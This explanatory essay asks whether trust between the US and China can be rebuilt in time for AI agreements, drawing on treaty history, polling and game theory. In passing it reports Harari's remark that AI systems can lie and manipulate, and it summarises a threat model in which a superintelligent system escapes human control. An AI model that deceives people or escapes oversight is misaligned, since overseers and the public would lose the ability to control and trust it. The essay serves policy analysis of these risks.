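# Can lost trust between states and within societies be rebuilt in time for agreements on AI?

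## What is a trust deficit, and why is it said to block agreements on AI?

A trust deficit is a level of trust too low for an agreement that both sides would gain from. In debates on artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase mostly refers to the United States and China. These two countries accounted for more than 70 per cent of global AI investment in 2025 and 80 per cent of breakthrough research, according to Capri (2026) in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* Many people who want governments to agree on safeguards or limits for AI say that distrust is an obstacle. They usually mean distrust between the two governments, but citizens also distrust their own governments, and both groups distrust the companies that build the systems.

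The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari described the difficulty in *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (2025), a talk at the China Development Forum in Beijing that March. When he asks the people who lead AI development why they move so fast despite the risks, almost all of them say that they would rather go carefully, but that their competitors would not slow down and the most ruthless would end up dominating the world. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent systems they are trying to build, the same people say that they could. Harari calls this a paradox. Humans have thousands of years of experience with one another and have extended trust from bands of a few dozen people to nations of more than a billion. They have almost no experience with AI, and even primitive systems can already lie and manipulate. He concludes that people should build more trust among themselves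 before they build superintelligent AI, but says that trust between humans is now collapsing all over the world.

Harari is reporting private conversations and names nobody, so his "almost all" is hard to check. The first answer has public parallels. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Good Morning America (2026) in June that a pause in AI development would work only if every relevant player joined it, including geopolitical adversaries, and only if others could verify it. He did not trust China to act responsibly during a pause. But the second answer fits Amodei badly. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he counts loss of control over AI systems among the serious risks and asks the industry to slow down.

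A developer might also tell Harari that there is no paradox, because a company designs and tests its own AI and cannot do this with a foreign rival. Harari anticipates this objection and answers that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so a safe design does not guarantee safe behaviour later. That reply depends heavily on his definition, since a system can change without becoming unpredictable. His practical conclusion still holds, because if developers race out of distrust for one another, more trust between them would let them slow down, whatever they believe about their machines.

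### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is a belief that another party will probably honour its side of a bargain even when it could gain by cheating. Trustworthiness is the other party's actual disposition to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* similarly treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person trusted. Each can occur without the other, since people sometimes trust swindlers and doubt honest strangers. Trust is also usually limited to particular actions. Washington might trust Beijing to answer an emergency line but not to report how large an AI model it is training.

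Reliance is broader than trust. To rely on something is to plan on its happening. A traveller with an early flight relies on her alarm clock and is disappointed if it fails. If a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother, she has reason to feel betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier used this difference in reaction to distinguish trust from mere reliance, and many philosophers have followed her. Someone who closely monitors and constrains another party may rely on it without trusting it much, which is why proposals for AI agreements so often come with proposals for inspection.

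Philosophers disagree about whether a trustworthy party needs the right motive. Some hold that trusting people just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Russell Hardin held that a trustworthy party must also treat the other's interests as part of its own because it wants the relationship to last. Baier required goodwill. Goodwill is a lot to expect between rival states, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd did not require it. He defined trust as a belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation (quoted in Wheeler 2008). Wheeler doubts definitions of this kind because a party that pursues only its own advantage can never pass up a profitable chance to cheat.

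In diplomacy, confidence is the expectation that the other side will reciprocate, and it grows when the other side keeps its word. Andornino and Caffarena (2024), in *From Trust Deficits to Pervasive Mistrust*, point out that a state can show that it keeps agreements only where an agreement already exists. A first deal on a new technology has no such record. For fuller trust, they adapt Hardin's idea and look for a state that has widened its own interests to include its partner's, accepting losses that it cannot easily undo. Their example is Japan, which led the rescue of the Trans-Pacific trade agreement after the first Trump administration withdrew. The Japanese government took account of its partners' interest in high trade standards and went ahead despite opposition from Japanese farmers.

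Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing offers a simpler breakdown in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (2025). Drawing on dictionary entries and usage in international relations, Xiao divides trust into credibility, predictability and reliability. Roughly, others must be able to believe what a state says, foresee what it will do and count on it to perform. Xiao argues that mutual suspicion has made credibility impossible to achieve, and that the early foreign policy of Donald Trump's second term made predictability scarce. Reliability suffers because AI models fabricate facts and work in ways that are hard to inspect. This technical problem also complicates promises between governments, because a state acting in good faith could break a commitment about AI if its own AI system misbehaved.

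Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, sees the erosion of trust as the most immediate constraint on cooperation between the United States and China. Xiao observes that both governments worry about losing control of military AI and about the misuse of models that generate text and images, yet these shared worries have rarely led to practical cooperation. Each side first asks whether a proposal would help the other. On Xiao's account, Western security policy tends to treat trust as something that rules and transparency gradually produce, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition for cooperation. If that is right, an American offer to begin with inspections and let trust follow reverses the order China tends to prefer.

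A trust deficit, in the strict sense, exists when states with compatible preferences fail to cooperate because policy-makers misjudge the other side's motives. Larson (1997) argues in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that this happens often. If the other side really would cheat, low trust is accurate rather than a deficit, and raising it would only make the trusting state easier to exploit. Blaming a trust deficit for the lack of AI agreements therefore assumes that there is a deal both sides would prefer to keep. That assumption is open to dispute. Capri describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it were confident enough that the other would too.

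### Whose distrust can stop an agreement

Distrust between governments is the obvious obstacle to agreements on AI. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown in the most advanced AI. He added that nobody could verify whether China honoured a commitment: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". By that reasoning, the United States should reject a mutual slowdown even if it would make both countries safer.

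Citizens' distrust of their own government blocks agreements less directly. Suppose a president signs an agreement to cap the size of AI models, but much of the public suspects that officials plan to exempt the firms that fund their campaigns. The legislature may refuse to ratify the agreement, or the next government may withdraw from it. A foreign partner that expects this has little reason to make concessions in the first place.

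Private firms build the leading American AI systems, so a promise by Washington about AI is largely a promise about what those firms will do, and somebody has to check whether they are doing it. Amodei proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with the threat of heavy fines. He expects evaluators without such backing either to end up in jobs at the company they are watching or to be outmatched by it, and he likens the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron. Karpf's view is a forecast about a scheme that Anthropic had only just promised to adopt, not evidence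 that the scheme fails. But if officials in Beijing shared his doubt, the evaluators' reports would do little to convince them that the United States was complying, even if they believed the White House meant its promise.

### From a hotline to a halt

An AI governance agreement is any commitment between states about AI, and some commitments require far more trust than others. Larson's rule of thumb, quoted by Andornino and Caffarena, is that large decisions need more trust because betrayal would do much more harm. Declarations require the least trust. For example, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, cited in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, holds that countries can best address many AI risks through international cooperation, a statement that gives signatories almost nothing to cheat on.

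A hotline requires slightly more trust. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) discusses the formal AI dialogue and emergency channel that the United States and China have set up. Each side has to believe that the other will answer and will not lie about an incident in progress. A government that is wrong about this has given up very little, though it may act on false reassurance in a crisis.

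Even so, a channel needs some political goodwill to stay open. Direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the American side used Track II dialogues, in which experts or former officials meet without formally representing their governments, to test ideas for restarting the talks. Formal negotiation followed, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to resume the military talks. Beran considers AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss, because each country fears that the other will use the technology, or control over its supply, as a weapon.

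Sharing testing practices requires more trust. *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that experts from both countries compare how they test AI models, without binding commitments. This would include red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Each side would still take a risk, because the other could collect its methods and offer little in return, or learn where its systems are weak. IFP, an American think tank, goes further and wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification, or ways of checking compliance without relying on a party's word.

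Agreements that limit AI itself have the highest stakes. Amodei's essay sketches four levels of agreement with China, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises as running from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. A government that does not want such weapons gives up little by joining the ban. But the third level would limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), and a country that kept to the limit while its rival did not could lose its lead permanently.

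In one of the most far-reaching proposals, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI advances by restricting the scale of training and some kinds of research. They make verification central to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. How much trust an agreement requires therefore depends on how well each side can check the other and on what each stands to lose.

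Xiao considers "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic for now and suggests more modest steps: exchanging information about system failures, agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses, and keeping communication lines open in a crisis. These steps would be meant to reduce miscalculations, whether or not trust grows.

### Two views of what can be done

On the pessimistic view, the actors who eroded trust are unlikely to rebuild it. Agreements on AI need trust, which would have to come from the conduct of the same governments and companies that eroded it, and they still have the same motives. No single author seems to make this whole argument, so this is a reconstruction. Larson provides two of the premises, that leaders often promote distrust of a foreign enemy to legitimise their rule or their foreign policy, and that distrust can lead policy-makers to dismiss the other side's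 cooperative signals. Capri comes closest to the conclusion, arguing that Washington and Beijing have both put national advantage ahead of cooperation on AI safety. He thinks middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the larger European states must now take on that work, while still trying to involve the two rivals.

The opposing view is that people can change arms races because people make them, each side building up mainly because it expects the other to do so. President John F. Kennedy gave the classic statement of this view in June 1963, during the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, when he called the belief that peace is impossible dangerous and defeatist: "Our problems are manmade; therefore they can be solved by man." Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and the societies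 that govern them choose to do, and he rejects the comparison to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. Karpf would not leave those choices to Amodei, but he also thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and he looks to regulation to change what companies find profitable.

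## Who eroded trust between states, and how do we know?

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that particular governments eroded the trust that AI agreements would need. We can check this against the public record of arms control, trade and diplomacy. Governments usually announce when they leave an agreement and give their reasons, and sometimes outside inspectors have already reported whether the other side was complying. A government can also violate an agreement while claiming to honour it, or let it expire. Only a violation is cheating, but a partner that has already made concessions may lose just as much from a lawful exit.

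### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Donald Trump promised as a candidate to dismantle the deal, and on 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States would leave it and reimpose sanctions. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) objected that the limits were weak and temporary, that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also said that documents Israel had just published on Iran's past nuclear work proved Iran had lied when it claimed peaceful intentions.

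When President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in 2018, he did not accuse Iran of exceeding the deal's limits, as UN News' *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'* (2018) pointed out. The next day Yukiya Amano, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*, 2018). The agency's inspectors monitored the deal, and all four of the agency's 2017 reports had verified Iran's compliance, according to *President Trump Withdraws the United States from the Iran Deal* (2018).

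Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, called the United States a country that "never adheres to its commitments", as quoted in HuffPost's *World leaders condemn Trump for withdrawing from Iran nuclear deal* (2018). The Government of Iran (2018) described the American withdrawal from the deal as unlawful and as the last of many American violations. Britain, France, Germany and the European Union stayed in the deal, and Iran did too at first. A year later, Iran's Supreme National Security Council ordered the country to stop some of its measures under the deal, the IAEA reported.

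This case supports the pessimists' premise better than any other here, because one leader made the decision on a known date, and inspectors had just confirmed that Iran was complying. Trump presented the withdrawal as evidence of his reliability. He had warned in October 2017 and January 2018 that he would leave unless the deal's flaws were fixed, and when he announced the withdrawal he said, "When I make promises, I keep them." That may have impressed his voters, but it gave Iran no reason to expect that the next president would keep an agreement the United States had signed. Inspections could not have removed that doubt, because they checked Iran's conduct and the doubt was about American politics.

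### Arms treaties with Russia

Responsibility is harder to assign for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile within the banned range. Russia denied it, later said the missile flew less than 500 kilometres, and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The Trump administration withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019. If the accusation was right, Russia had broken the treaty years earlier. The evidence came largely from American intelligence, so outsiders had to take one party's word for much of it. But NATO governments endorsed the finding, including some that had wanted to save the treaty.

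The Open Skies Treaty allowed more than thirty states to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration withdrew the United States in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's border. Russia defended its restrictions, complained about American ones, and left in December 2021, after the Biden administration declined to rejoin.

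In 2010, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) calls the suspension an "inevitable response" to the Biden administration's hostility and to American missile defences. American officials later judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists'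 *The Aftermath*. Without inspections, they could not easily confirm this or rule it out.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes how each government explained its position. Trump wanted a better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, objected that New START had left out Russia's large stock of tactical nuclear weapons, and wanted future talks to address China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen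 Jian, urged Washington to accept the Russian offer, blamed it for aggravating the arms race, and declined on China's behalf to join negotiations.

Nine months later, on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but Xi did leave out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, points out that these three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He blames Trump for letting New START expire and for turning down Putin's offer.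 That seems fair for the treaty's last months, but Putin had suspended the treaty three years earlier, which left no prospect of new inspections.

### Exits that a successor may reverse

Trump ordered withdrawals on a larger scale in his second term. On his first day, in January 2025, he ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the United Nations' framework convention on climate change. His administration described these bodies as wasteful or contrary to American interests. The United States left the Paris agreement under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump, a pattern that a negotiating partner has to plan for.

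Such reversals may already affect what China will offer. In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes a "tactical truce" between the two countries. She argues that Beijing sees Trump as a chance to change American policy on technology and Taiwan, but is unlikely to offer enough to get those changes because it expects Washington to return to competition. She also sees distrust throughout both bureaucracies. This is an analyst's reading of Chinese motives, but it shows how a history of reversals could lead China to discount an American president's promises, even if both presidents wanted a deal.

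### Disputed Chinese commitments

American complaints about China rest largely on two statements Xi made during his visit to Washington in September 2015. In one of them, standing beside Obama, he said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of placing anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles there. Chinese officials replied that the islands were Chinese territory, that the installations were defensive, and that American naval patrols were militarising the area. Xi had stated an intention rather than signed a treaty, so China could deny any legal breach. But American officials who had taken his statement as an assurance had good reason to trust later Chinese assurances less.

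During the same visit, both governments promised not to carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. In late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was no longer keeping to the agreement, and American prosecutors charged two Chinese men whom they linked to China's intelligence service. China denied the accusations. Neither side had agreed to inspections, and it is hard to prove in public who a hacker works for.

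Trade is an older grievance. In AFPC-USA's *Can the U.S. and China Rebuild Trust?*, Merle Hinrich, whose foundation promotes global trade, argues that many commitments China made on joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 "were not fulfilled in intent or spirit". He cites telecommunications and financial services, where China opened its markets less than it had promised. He also blames American politicians for deferring to multinational companies and failing to foresee the effects of moving factories abroad.

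In a Chinese account, Xiao traces the loss of trust to American strategy documents that have labelled China a rival since 2017, and to technology controls that Beijing took as an attempt to hold back its development. China saw these policies as hostile, but most of them broke no specific promise. Americans therefore tend to explain their distrust mostly by commitments they think China broke, while Chinese writers also cite American efforts to contain their country.

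### Does leaving a treaty cost a state its reputation?

If broken commitments erode trust, other states should become less willing to make agreements with a state that leaves one. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found that after a state leaves a multilateral treaty, the remaining members join 7–8 per cent fewer treaties with it. States that never belonged to the treaty show no significant change.

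The data covered 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. Schmidt identified 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty by itself. For each case, he counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other states ratified each year. He then compared the change among remaining members of the treaty it left with the change among similar non-members, a method called difference-in-differences. If ratifications in both groups had followed parallel trends before the exit, a gap that opened afterwards would probably be the exit's effect.

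The gap averaged 7.9 per cent over seven years. It was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and peaked at 9.8 per cent in the fourth year. Schmidt calculates that the 25 members of an average treaty would make 29 fewer ratifications alongside the departing state over those seven years than the 368 expected without the exit. The losses were larger after exits that attracted more public attention. They also spread to other subjects when the abandoned treaty concerned security or trade, where partners suffer more directly.

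These results count against the simple theory of reputation, in which a withdrawal shows that a state is generally unreliable. Withdrawals are public, so if that theory were right, non-members should react too. Schmidt explains the results by arguing that states learn mostly from what happens to them. Downs and Jones (2002) had already questioned the simple theory on other grounds in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, arguing that a broken commitment gives other states reason to revise their opinion of a state's reliability only on related agreements.

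Applied to AI, Schmidt's theory implies that China should react more strongly to the American exits from the Iran deal, the Paris agreement and the World Health Organization, all of which it belonged to, than to those from the INF Treaty, Open Skies and New START, which it never joined. But this goes well beyond the data, which end in 2010, exclude bilateral treaties such as New START, and include only nine exits from security treaties out of 222. The Iran deal would not count either, because it was a political agreement that nobody ratified. The average loss of about 8 per cent is probably too low for major treaties, because it includes exits from minor ones. Even so, a loss of that size is far from isolation, and states that leave treaties still find partners, including among the remaining members.

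### American opinion of China

Public attitudes are another measure of the damage and of how quickly it can change. The Pew Research Center has asked an online panel of American adults the same questions for several years. The results below are from Silver and Clancy (2026), *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*. All figures are from spring surveys except the latest one for "enemy", which is from January 2026.

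| Year | Favourable opinion of China | See China as an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21% | 34% |
| 2022 | 16% | 25% |
| 2023 | 14% | 38% |
| 2024 | 16% | 42% |
| 2025 | 21% | 33% |
| 2026 | 27% | 28% |

Americans have become less hostile to China since 2024, though 71 per cent still view it unfavourably. The share who see China as an enemy fell by a third in less than two years, and most now call it a competitor. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found a similar shift in July 2025, when 53 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

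Attitudes had also hardened quickly. In Pew's older telephone polls, favourable opinion of China fell from 38 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent in 2019. The share who saw China as an enemy in those polls rose from 15 per cent in 2012 to 26 per cent in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). These figures are not directly comparable with those from the online panel, where respondents gave less favourable answers at about the same time. Within the panel, the share seeing China as an enemy fell from 35 per cent in January 2022 to 25 per cent that spring, then rose to 38 per cent a year later. Russia invaded Ukraine between the first two surveys, which may have made China look less threatening by comparison.

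Party loyalty seems to matter as well. Among Republicans, the share calling China an enemy fell from 59 to 45 per cent between 2024 and 2025, around the time Trump returned to office, and has barely changed since. Among Democrats, the share kept falling, from 28 per cent in 2024 to 14 per cent in January 2026. Republicans aged 50 and over are also more likely to call China an enemy than younger Republicans, by 55 to 32 per cent.

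None of these questions measures trust directly. An American can stop calling China an enemy and still expect it to cheat on an AI agreement. The closest measure is confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, which only 17 per cent of Americans have, about twice the share in 2023. Sixty per cent also lack confidence in Trump's ability to make good decisions about China. But the figures do suggest that public hostility can ease within one presidential term without a major agreement first.

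Chinese opinion matters just as much to a deal, but polls in China are harder to interpret because respondents may hesitate to contradict the official line to a stranger. China's behaviour in negotiations is probably better evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, China held one round of nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, then refused to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks remained suspended over the next two years while American poll numbers improved.

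### The limits of blame

Some consequential decisions can be traced to individual leaders: Trump on Iran and Open Skies, Putin on New START's inspections and, if the American account is right, Xi on the Spratly Islands. But a tally of withdrawals would exaggerate the American share of the blame, because a government has to announce that it is leaving a treaty but can deny for years that it is secretly cheating or has broken an informal assurance. Schmidt notes that his data miss states that stop complying without formally withdrawing. Such data therefore make a country that tends to withdraw formally look worse than one that stays and cheats.

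A deeper objection is that states may stop cooperating because their power or interests change, and that leaving a treaty only makes the change official. Schmidt tested this by checking whether cooperation was already falling before states withdrew. He found no sign that it was, which suggests that withdrawals usually do some damage of their own. His results are averages, so they are weaker evidence about a rivalry between two great powers, where the balance of power may shift over decades.

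Nuclear arms control shows how such a shift can undermine an agreement without anyone breaking it. When Obama and Medvedev signed New START, China's arsenal was small enough for both to leave aside. It has since grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times. In February 2026, DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. China broke no promise by building these weapons, since it had never accepted a limit, and it still has far fewer than the United States or Russia. The result was a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

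Chinese leaders decided to build the warheads, but no single leader was responsible for the economic growth that helped pay for them. Hinrich describes how Western demand and investment by firms such as Caterpillar and HP drove China's early export boom, which Western governments encouraged or allowed. Xiao dates American anxiety to China's rapid growth early in this century, well before most of the broken commitments described here. Trump could have accepted Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year, but China's arsenal would still have been larger than in 2010, when Washington was willing to limit its strategic weapons in a treaty with Russia alone.

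## Does an agreement between rivals need trust at all?

If states abandon agreements when their interests change, negotiators might do better to seek bargains that both sides will want to keep than to seek trust. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister of Israel, took this view of the conflict with the Palestinians. According to E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, he argued that every leader will protect his own state's objectives at any cost, so the two sides should respect each other's interests and look for a deal that benefits both.

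A deal that benefits both sides can still fail, because each side may gain more by cheating or may fear that the other will cheat. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out when this happens and how much trust would prevent it.

### One choice, two games

Suppose two states have agreed not to build the most powerful AI. Each must then decide whether to restrain its development or to race, without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for one state, and the other faces the same choice with the same values.

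| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, or trust dilemma. Racing while the other state holds back brings a lead, but also the dangers of a powerful and hastily built system, so it is worth slightly less than mutual restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither state could do better by changing its own choice alone. The game is also called a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to disarmament. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

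Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that its rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, because it pays 4 if the rival restrains and nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint pays if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

A state that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back should therefore race, even though it would rather both held back. If the rival is equally unsure, it will race too, and each will end up with 2 instead of 4, which is the trust deficit in this example.

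Suppose an early-warning system lets a state notice a rival's race soon enough to limit the damage, which raises its worst payoff from 0 to 1. Restraint is then the better choice if 4p + (1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p), so the threshold falls to 1/2, and 60 per cent is enough. Jervis explains that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, whereas a hunter who will starve without a meal today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. He sees the same issue in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, and supporters thought this would almost certainly be catastrophic. They could have agreed completely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme.

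If racing against a rival that holds back yields 5 instead of 3, and the worst payoff is back at 0, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A state then does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Holding back would be the better choice only if 4p > 5p + 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival holds back. That requires p to be greater than 2, which is impossible, so no level of trust is enough.

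Governments do not have such numbers, and they can misjudge the game by leaving out one of its outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not consider what would happen if neither built.

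### Kydd's account of trust

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) starts from the fact that states do not know their rivals' preferences. In his models, some states only want security and have the preferences of the assurance game, while others want to expand and have the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows only its own type. Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) describes trust in Kydd's sense as the probability that the other side is benign. Two states that only want security can cooperate if each considers this probability high enough.

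On this account, trust matters only under uncertainty. If everybody knows that a rival would rather exploit than cooperate, only the fear of punishment can make it cooperate. Kydd's definition offers an answer to the objection about profitable cheating that Wheeler takes from the philosopher Martin Hollis. A state that is trustworthy in Kydd's sense gives up nothing it wants by not cheating, because it values mutual cooperation more than exploiting its partner. Hollis could fairly reply that this is a match of interests rather than trust.

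Kydd's measure differs from p in the example above, which is the chance that the rival will hold back, because a rival that wants only security may still race out of fear. Suppose Washington thinks it 80 per cent likely that Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but only 75 per cent likely that, if so, Beijing would trust Washington enough to hold back. Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing holds back is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, which is below the two-thirds threshold. A government with a record of leaving agreements therefore has to worry about its own reputation even when it thinks the other side would prefer mutual restraint.

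In Kydd's models, two states that both want only security sometimes end up in an arms race, but races in which at least one side is expansionist are far more common. He thinks the Cold War began as the second kind, with an initially trusting United States facing a Soviet Union that may well have been expansionist. If he is right, much distrust between rivals is justified, and people who hope that the AI race is a misunderstanding should be less hopeful. But the Cold War illustrates the theory and doesn't test it, because almost any course of events fits the models under some set of beliefs. It is also an awkward illustration, because stronger states are more likely to be expansionist in the models, and the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union in 1945.

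Yoder and Haynes tested one of the models in a Purdue University laboratory with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired players at random and gave each one either benign or hostile payoffs. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. Each pair then played two rounds, the first of which gave players a chance to show good intentions. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) had argued that trustworthy players can reassure each other through costly signals, which are acts that an untrustworthy player would usually avoid. In the 2005 book he argued that they can do this however little they trust each other at the start.

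The students found cooperation harder than that. When the odds were one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when first-round stakes were in the middle range, where signals should work best. Higher initial trust produced significantly more cooperation. Students playing for about a dollar a round are a poor stand-in for governments, but they had the large advantage of knowing the exact odds.

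### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman derive their view that the race is a trust dilemma from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows from these assumptions, without claiming that either is true.

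From these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. The leading state could avoid this risk only if the rival did not grasp the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win. Ignorance would contradict the assumption that governments understand the technology. Secrecy is unlikely for a project of that size. A rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave no time for caution.
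- **Loss of control.** A system that could overpower the strongest militaries would be disastrous if it escaped human control. Katzke and Futerman also think that a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. A sudden leap would leave little time to develop methods of control.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project meant to protect democracy could therefore end it.

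Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would build superintelligence only if it expected the other to do so. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. (This reading assumes that their table lists the column player's payoff first in each cell. In the usual order, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.) If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint has the higher expected payoff when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), so a state needs to be only just over 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

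That low threshold depends on treating a mutual race as almost as bad as being left behind. If holding back alone is worth −20, because the rival gains permanent control, the threshold rises from 11 to 72 per cent. It is higher still in another of the paper's examples, where the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build its own, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. Holding back would be safer only if the chance of China building the system fell below 10 per cent, so the United States would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build it.

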